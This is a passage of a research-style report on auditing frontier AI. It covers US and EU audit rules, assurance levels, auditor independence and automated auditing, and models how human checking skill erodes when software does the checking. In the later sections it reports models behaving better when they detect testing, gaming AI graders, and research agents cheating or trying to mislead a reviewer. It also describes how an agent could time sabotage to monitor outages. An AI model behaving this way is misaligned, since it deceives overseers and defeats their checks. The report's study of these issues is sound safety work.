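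Alkan thinks firms are much less ready for the second job. The FRC says that clients' use of advanced technology has had minimal impact on audits so far, so few audit teams have had practice. Germany has gone further than most countries. Its standard-setter, the IDW, has issued a standard for auditing AI systems, and about 60% of German audit firms have an AI competence center, though a center may not have many competent people in it.

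Alkan also cites a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 American business leaders, 78% of whom lacked full confidence that their organization could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. The survey measures clients' readiness rather than auditors', and Grant Thornton sells advice on the subject.

### Whether accountants could take over AI auditing

Accountants already have much of what AI auditing lacks, including rules of evidence, legal liability and a regulator that inspects their work. They know how to examine an organization's controls and are used to relying on specialists. A financial auditor who can't judge a pension liability brings in an actuary and stays responsible for the opinion, much as Brundage and colleagues expect a lead AI auditor to do. Laws such as the new one in Illinois are starting to require AI audits, and some firms are already seeking the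 work. PwC's US chief says the firm is hiring more data scientists and engineers and fewer accountants, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*.

One argument against comparing AI audits to financial audits is that accounting rules specify how to value a loan or record a sale, whereas nobody has agreed how to measure whether a model is safe. Much more of an AI audit therefore depends on judgment and on challenging the client, the areas where FRC inspectors find financial auditors weakest. Companies must also keep books that an auditor can trace back to the original transaction. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that AI oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

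Audit firms would bring new conflicts of interest too. They sell advice on adopting AI, and they usually get the language models in their own tools from outside providers. The FRC notes that these providers may refuse to share their training data even with an audit firm that needs to assess the model. If a firm audited the developer whose model its audit software runs on, it would be auditing its own supplier, and a harsh report could disrupt all its other audits.

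These objections are stronger against handing AI auditing to accountants than against copying their institutions. Liability and outside inspection would be useful whoever did the technical work, but having the audited company pay its auditor is the practice least worth copying.

Any firm that enters the field will also have to decide what its first-year staff do. AI audits involve dull work too, such as checking that reported test scores match the logs or tracing a model change to the person who approved it. A firm could give these tasks to trainees and have software repeat them as a check. That would cost more than using software alone, and a client comparing bids would see only the higher price.

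## AI auditors in 2026 and the laws that call for them

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred full-time staff, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes, examine the most advanced AI models from outside the companies that build them. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Neither the law nor the promise settles who is qualified to do the audits.

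### Who examines frontier models now

The largest of these organizations is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. Among the nonprofits, METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. These rough counts come from public information and are almost a year old. Individual projects can be very small. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks on a review at OpenAI that METR published in October 2026.

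The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in over five times AISI's budget. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors usually have a fraction of a developer's staff, computing power and specialized tools. Assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often get only days. Governments also struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the work under public supervision.

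CAISI's access depends on the companies' consent. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Officials told CGTN (2026) that these were renegotiated versions of Biden-era deals. That month, President Trump canceled a signing event for an order on federal review of frontier models because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) reports that he later signed a version without ceremony and that the collaboration was voluntary. Voluntary testing has still been useful, since AISI and CAISI found safety problems in earlier models that the developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues.

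Many commercial assurance firms already test companies' computer security or report on their controls, and some AI developers hire them for this. They know how to sample records and check whether staff follow a procedure. They have much less experience with risks specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers a developer sets by training it) or an attack that makes a model ignore its safeguards.

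Some of the best-known people in outside evaluation learned the field at AI developers. Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing nonprofit AVERI, used to work at OpenAI, as did METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three people are a small sample, but other auditors probably also learned the field at the companies under audit, since few other places let anyone work on the largest models.

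Auditors who have worked for AI developers bring knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere, but they also bring old loyalties and, often, shares in a former employer, which can be hard to sell at short notice if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit. They acknowledge that a subcontractor could then do all the real work while the lead auditor is in charge only in name. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may discourage this.

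### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

The paper proposes audits in which outsiders, with deep, secure access to non-public information, would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's many authors work at organizations that would carry out or benefit from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to examine its case for more auditing carefully, though these authors also know the most about the obstacles.

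Its main technical argument is that auditors should examine the whole company rather than a single model, because an accurate finding about one model can be a poor guide to the company's overall risk. An auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled while the company's own staff use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The company may also relax a filter the week after the audit, or store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

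The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage and colleagues leave out the gradual loss of human skill as people rely on AI for analysis. They treat that loss as a risk to society at large, though they do not oppose auditing it. So a developer could pass every audit they describe while its products weakened the expertise that future auditors need.

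The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because a few weeks of testing cannot justify as much confidence as years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues admit that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
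| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's workings, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
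| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them about how it works. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff how decisions are really made. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

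Access determines much of what an auditor can find. With black-box access, an auditor sends questions to a model and reads the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the process, such as the model's written reasoning, while white-box access includes the weights and everything the model computes. Auditors may also need training data, source code, incident records and a version of the model without its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, for example, black-box testing shows that the refusal held up against the auditor's attempts. To learn how much the model could tell someone who got past its safeguards, the auditor needs a version without them.

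Companies have good reasons to protect this material, so the paper suggests that auditors work on company premises, on monitored devices, or in secure computing environments. These environments should also stop the company from watching the tests, since a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them.

The independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company, firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and no client should provide too much of a firm's revenue. Elsewhere, the limit for one client is typically 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in this market, because a firm with six equal clients and no other business gets about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of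 clients.

### Internal audit as a complement

A developer's own audit staff cannot provide independent assurance, but unlike a visiting team, they work in the company all year, know which records exist, and can check within days whether a manager has fixed a fault. If they keep their test plans and results, an external auditor can repeat a sample of the tests instead of redoing all of them. Much of an AAL-2 audit would work this way. Penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems, has a similar division of labor. The outside experts find weaknesses that good security staff have overlooked, but those staff still have to protect the systems for the rest of the year.

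Internal reviewers need someone to act on what they find. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before one of the models was involved in a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI ignored the concerns. Like Carl Bass at Arthur Andersen, they apparently saw the problem but could not get anyone to address it. An external auditor who interviews such staff in private could bring their concerns to the board.

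### What the laws and promises require of auditors

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits, although an earlier version of New York's law included an audit requirement that was later dropped.

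| Rule | Outside examination | Requirements for the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A compliance audit every year from 2028 | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest between auditor and developer; no payment that depends on the result |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | None, though companies must describe how they use third parties to assess risk | None |
| White House Accord | External auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Not defined |
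| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent external evaluation, for companies that sign | Must be qualified; the duty depends on finding such people |
| EU AI Act, for organizations using high-risk systems | None by this duty; the organization appoints its own human overseers | Necessary competence, training and authority |

Illinois gives the most detail on auditor competence. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that competence includes experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An audit firm can therefore qualify by hiring experts for each job. This allows the mixed teams that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the firm's permanent staff may be unable to judge the subcontractors' work. The act doesn't require a license or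 an exam, and the company that chooses the auditor is the first to decide whether the auditor is competent.

The independence test is narrow too. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, the test would stop a developer from hiring an audit firm that owns shares in the developer. But the audit provisions don't ban auditors from selling advice to the developer, limit how many years they can serve, or require a waiting period for former employees. Auditors must disclose in the report any conflicts of interest among their staff. Congress set stricter rules for accountants in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron.

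Auditors in Illinois will mainly check whether a developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the score passes a limit. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, that the score was under the limit and that the right manager signed off. A biologist with experience of AI testing might also ask whether the questions resembled anything a weapon maker needs to know, or whether better prompting would have raised the score. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. An auditor with or without the biologist's expertise might reasonably conclude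 that the company had substantially complied.

The act lets auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents the company has published with redactions. But the company may make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes, which would make a long technical review difficult. Auditors must assess internal controls, describe their methods and explain any material deviation from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The engrossed bill gave state officials a redacted copy too, so they might not see the evidence they would need to judge the auditor.

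*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company that skips a required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first penalty is about equal to Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for the price of an AAL-2 audit. Neither sum would matter much to a company of this size, so compliance will probably depend more on publicity and on customers who ask to see the report. Publicity can also make companies cautious about what an auditor writes down. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process.

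The White House Accord has no penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026, and Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes a later meeting between the companies and administration officials. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

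The companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor chosen that early could influence the standards and might improve them, but would be checking their own work if they helped write a company's controls and then reported on them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the Accord for not defining who can conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which, like its competitor A-LIGN, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favored accredited auditors. Her point about the missing definitions is still correct, and she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

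The EU's AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk system, for example to screen job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also mentions that overseers should be aware of automation bias. These overseers work for the organization that uses the system, so they are not independent auditors, and the act does not require them to practice the task without AI to stay qualified.

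The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to an audit rule. Companies that sign it agree to independent external evaluation of their most capable models, including after release, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta and Chinese developers had not signed. The exception for a shortage of assessors reflects the state of the field, but it weakens the duty where expertise is scarcest. In Illinois, a company must hire an auditor every year, so a shortage may instead lower the standard for who counts as competent.

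### What auditors can see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside team can learn with unusual access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used the company's internal data to estimate how quickly its models were improving. On well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders probably could not have established this from published test scores, which don't show how much of the research AI was doing.

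Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This concern is plausible, since competitors would want a detailed account of what speeds up AI research. But readers cannot judge from the evidence whether they would have reached the same estimate. They have to rely on METR's competence, and other experts have little evidence for checking it.

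Redactions also limit who can learn the skill. METR's staff now know what this kind of internal evidence looks like and which parts are informative. A researcher elsewhere can read their conclusion but can't practice on the evidence behind it the way a radiology resident practices on old X-rays. Brundage and colleagues found in January that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They rarely if ever saw training data, a model's internal workings or basic documents on how the developer had trained it. Someone with only that access can become very good at questioning a model without learning what a suspicious training log looks like.

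Testing is also harder for outside evaluators. They face strict limits on how many questions they can send, and developers may update a model halfway through a test or quietly substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy. Outside evaluators then have to work out whether a strange result comes from the model, the test or the connection, while employees can ask the engineer who made the change.

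A company that chooses its evaluators therefore also influences who becomes an expert. METR needs good relations with developers to get future access, which could tempt any evaluator to soften its findings. Its criticism of the August risk report suggests that it was still willing to disagree with Anthropic, though outsiders would not know if it had left other criticisms out.

Other arrangements could protect the evidence without limiting it to one team. A second group could read the full version under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agrees. METR did something similar for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It read the unredacted text and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose that at AAL-3 an oversight body receive unredacted audit reports and inspect the audits. Some older evidence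 could also become training material once competitors had little to gain from it.

### Whether a legal duty can create a profession

One objection to the Illinois act is that it describes a profession that doesn't exist. The law firm Latham & Watkins comes close to this view. It expects the requirements to shrink the pool of candidates significantly in the short term, because financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

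The reply is that steady demand creates a profession. A nonprofit that depends on grants and occasional invitations can't easily promise anyone a career, but if several large companies must buy an audit every year, a firm can hire beginners and expect to have work for them. Developers also have more than a year before the duty begins, and Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience in cybersecurity or algorithmic auditing could gain the missing knowledge by then. Some are already combining skills. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC, which pairs an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. It certifies products that use AI rather than the developers of frontier models, so it provides only part of what Illinois needs.

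The field seems to have enough people for basic audits. If ten companies fall under the act and each audit takes eight people four months, the work comes to 320 person-months, or about 27 people working for a full year, out of a field of a few hundred. Brundage and colleagues likewise think the field could probably provide the lower assurance levels widely if it drew on people from neighboring professions and universities. But if each company needed a permanent team of 30, as it might for an AAL-3 audit, the ten companies would need 300 people, roughly everyone now working in the field. Many of those people also have shares in a developer, specialize in a single risk or have never examined an organization's controls.

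History only partly supports the case for mandates. American accountants had licenses and exams decades before federal law made audits compulsory, so that law enlarged an existing profession. New York City's bias audits are a closer precedent, because the city created the demand before anyone had settled what a competent auditor was. Firms began selling the audits, but the city agency missed most of the potential problems that the state comptroller's staff found in those audits.

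Illinois will probably get its auditors, but it is doubtful that anyone will be able to tell the good ones from the bad. Brundage and colleagues want more demand for audits, but warn that too much too soon would encourage firms to churn out poor ones. They recommend public reports, at least every quarter, on how many audits the field can do at a given quality, so that legislators don't require more than competent people can supply.

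### Proposals for accrediting, appointing and paying auditors

Brundage and colleagues would start with accreditation. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates would cover specialties such as biosecurity or testing what a model can do. Uncertified people could still do technical work on an audit, which would let beginners learn on real cases. They also see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a large source of auditors, since many have the technical skills and could use the income. But a graduate student who hopes for a job at a developer next year also has a conflict of interest, and it won't appear on a register of shareholdings.

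Certificates lose their value if nobody checks their holders' work. The paper therefore proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. It would set standards with government approval, pay better than the government does and be able to withdraw accreditation. To limit industry influence, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

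Meanwhile, evaluators have begun to set their own terms. METR, AVERI, RAND and five other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, payment must not depend on results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and should choose their own methods instead of merely confirming the developer's. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to find an auditor who asks for less access. But a voluntary standard can't help much if the company can hire someone who hasn't adopted it.

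Brundage and colleagues consider payment the most urgent of these questions, and wanted progress on alternatives to payment by the audited company before the end of 2026. Illinois and the White House have both left companies to choose and pay their own auditors. Instead, a regulator could collect the money and distribute it to auditors, or insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurers are better placed to do this for ordinary business losses than for catastrophes with no history of claims. An industry levy could be small. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would raise $1 million a year from a company at the Illinois threshold, about the lowest estimate for the cost of an AAL-2 audit, and many times that from the largest companies.

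Even if someone else paid for the audit, a developer could still choose its auditor. If a regulator or an industry body appointed the auditors, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with more work, but the appointing body would need staff who could recognize a good audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would show that the certificate was not yet very reliable, but agreement would not prove that both auditors were right, since they might miss the same problems. The developer would also have to let the second team see everything it had shown the first.

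## AI systems as auditors

The loss of human expertise would matter much less if AI could audit AI. A language model can read every record instead of a sample, repeat a test overnight, and work for a few dollars an hour. People can also be poor checkers, like the lawyers whose keyword searches found only a fifth of the relevant documents. AI systems already do much of the routine work of testing other AI systems. Whether they can replace expert auditors depends on whether someone already knows what to measure, and on who can tell when an AI auditor is wrong.

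### What an automated audit does

Petri is an open-source tool for auditing how an AI model behaves. A person describes a situation, such as a customer who insists on a false belief about a medicine. One AI model then plays the customer in a conversation with the model under test, changing tactics over several turns. Another reads the transcript and grades it against written criteria, such as whether the tested model gave in.

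People still choose the situations, write the criteria, and decide how bad a score must be before a company delays a release. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for giving AI systems any safety task with a numerical result that is easy to verify, such as an auditing game in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. The post leaves people to decide which numbers are worth improving, and notes that some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models.

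A model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in September 2026 that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this had made its own tests of GPT-6 Astra less informative. Human auditors have the same problem, but automated grading adds another. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, and an auditor could test it by having people regrade a sample of transcripts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

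### Fixing failures that someone can measure

The best evidence for handing this work to AI comes from research on fixing faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and inventing facts. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each one for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again.

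The score covered three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one was closed by training. They combined the figures with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

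The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and almost all of the gains also appeared in Petri audits. When the agents worked on one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over, so their success depended partly on people choosing a good set of benchmarks.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of those seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and preserved the model's general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents'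 result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

In an early experiment closer to what a developer might do, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise that score, so the result is weaker evidence about behavior that Petri doesn't test.

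The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approves methods. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

### Judging research proposals

Much of auditing is deciding which questions deserve attention, and auditors can't get the answer from a benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

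Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion. It rose to 68% for revised opinions held with strong confidence, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The benchmark therefore covers cases on which experts can agree after discussion, which may not include an auditor's hardest decisions.

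With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one fits the question. Correcting that fault might not improve a model's judgment in general. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people, who had about ten minutes per proposal, nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

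Newer models haven't closed the gap so far. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. But models may be better at other kinds of research judgment. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments for a given problem, which is a narrower task than deciding which problem matters.

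Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider what could happen if people hand over the vaguer parts of safety research to AI. Even if no AI system sabotages the work, the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI reviewers miss. The team would then go ahead, wrongly confident that it had made the model safe, whereas a team that knew it had failed could wait or try something else.

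### Measuring how well a checker detects errors

Any test of an auditor has to count false alarms as well as caught faults, because an auditor who rejects everything catches every fault. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and rejected none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

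Gan and Gan, whose model of human checking the rules for pilots and reactor operators helped to motivate, use a standard measure called d′ (d-prime) that takes account of both:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the reviewer flags. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, a reviewer who catches half the errors with a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.645. Someone who flags cases at random scores 0, however many they flag. LLaMA-3.3-70B scored about 0.8 with the aggressive prompt.

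The square of d′ is useful because it adds up across independent sources of evidence. Suppose a reviewer gets a noisy reading on each case, and faulty cases give higher readings on average than clean ones. Then d′ is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Combining independent readings reduces the noise. Statisticians measure this with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and the precisions of independent readings add together. Since d′ squared is proportional to precision, its parts add as well:

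d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker

The baseline is what people without special training could detect from simple tests. Gan and Gan set it at 0.25, enough to catch about 13% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. They then simulate three organizations that differ only in how informative their checker is. Each has used its checker for a long time and settled on the amount of practice and training that minimizes its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. The checker then fails for 30 periods (Gan and Gan don't specify how long a period is).

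| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Checker | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

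With the strongest checker working, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09. Subtracting 1.645 for the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 2.445. The detection rate is the share of a bell curve below that point, which is 99.3%. When that checker fails, d′² falls to 0.73 and d′ to 0.85, and the same steps give a detection rate of 21.5%.

These are simulated results, and Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration instead of estimating them from a real workplace.

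### Why a better checker reduces the incentive to keep skill

More evidence helps less when a reviewer already has plenty. For the people in the right-hand column, one more unit of skill would raise detection from about 53% to 64% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strongest. Practicing by hand is slower than working with the machine, and the time lost is the same with either checker, so the organization with the better checker gives its people less practice.

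The extra skill would still be valuable during a failure, but in the simulation the checker is down only 20% of the time. On average over a long history, the organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during failures alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

Managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full harm of every missed error. Real organizations often pass some of that harm to others, which makes the loss of skill worse. In the model, an organization with the middle checker that bears only 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and it detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

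The result assumes that human skill adds information even when the checker is working. If people mattered only when the checker failed, improving it would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The result also assumes that people get worse at checking when they practice less. Unaided detection fell after AI arrived in Polish colonoscopy centers, which is consistent with this assumption, but the drop could have had other causes.

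A company or regulator could require enough human skill to detect half of all errors during any failure. In the simulation, this requirement adds no cost for organizations using the two weaker checkers, because they already have enough skill. It raises the cost of using the strongest checker by about 15%, but that organization still spends about a third less than the one with the middle checker when both start with the same skill. The simulation therefore gives more support to using a better checker and paying separately to maintain human skill than to keeping a worse checker.

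Such a minimum matters more if someone can choose when errors occur. An AI agent that waited for an outage before sabotaging its work could face reviewers who miss 78.5% of errors, even though they miss under 9% on average over the years. Gan and Gan point out that plans for controlling untrustworthy AI often assume that a human audit always reveals an attack. If the auditors' skill declines, such a plan becomes less safe even if the monitoring software and the number of audits stay the same.

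### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time, so an organization needs more than the minimum skill when a failure begins. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill, loses 10% of what it has each period, and has to wait four periods before new training takes effect. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729, and falls short in all three. To have 1 unit left in the last period before new training counts, it has to start with

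1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

Skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. In general, the starting skill is the required skill divided by the survival rate (here 0.9) raised to the power of one less than the number of waiting periods.

The required skill depends on the target error-detection and false-alarm rates. Catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms takes a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93, or 8.56 when squared. Subtracting the baseline leaves 8.31 units of skill. With the same loss and delay, the organization would need about 11.4 units at the start, over four times as many as the organization with the middle checker has.

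Several things can reduce this figure. Trainees partway through a course may qualify in time, and checking by hand during the failure may restore skill. An organization can also accept more false alarms. If the organization with the strongest checker flags 20% of clean cases instead of 5%, its detection rate at the start of a failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, but someone then has to handle four times as many false alarms.

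### When skill and software reinforce each other

Some checking tools produce evidence that only an expert can interpret. The algorithm that sorted chest X-rays into clusters was useful because a radiologist recognized the drains in the images. In Gan and Gan's terms, such a tool is a complement to skill, so improving it would give an employer more reason to pay for experts.

Sources of evidence can also complement each other when an organization tolerates very few false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a reviewer with only the baseline evidence catches about 3% of errors, because weak evidence rarely meets such a strict threshold. One more unit of evidence adds 8 percentage points and the next adds 9, so each source makes the other more useful. This can happen only when the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and the reviewer catches fewer than half the errors. A checker that weak is unlikely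 to replace many auditors. Once a checker with only the baseline evidence catches half the errors, further improvements again reduce the incentive to keep skill.

### A second checker or a pause

An organization may need little or no reserve of human expertise if it has another way to catch errors. In the simulation, a backup as informative as the weakest checker would raise detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to about 53%, even for the organization with the least skill. The backup must make different mistakes, because scores can be added only when the sources of evidence are independent.

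An auditor whose software fails can usually delay the report, and a developer can postpone a release or suspend a service. For an ordinary annual audit, a pause may be cheaper than keeping a large reserve of experts. Pausing is less practical for a monitor that watches thousands of agents all day, because the agents would have to stop working until it was running again.

But people have to know that the checker has failed before they can pause or switch to a backup. An outage is obvious, whereas a checker that has become unreliable because the work has changed will keep producing reports.

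### Testing people and checkers with planted errors

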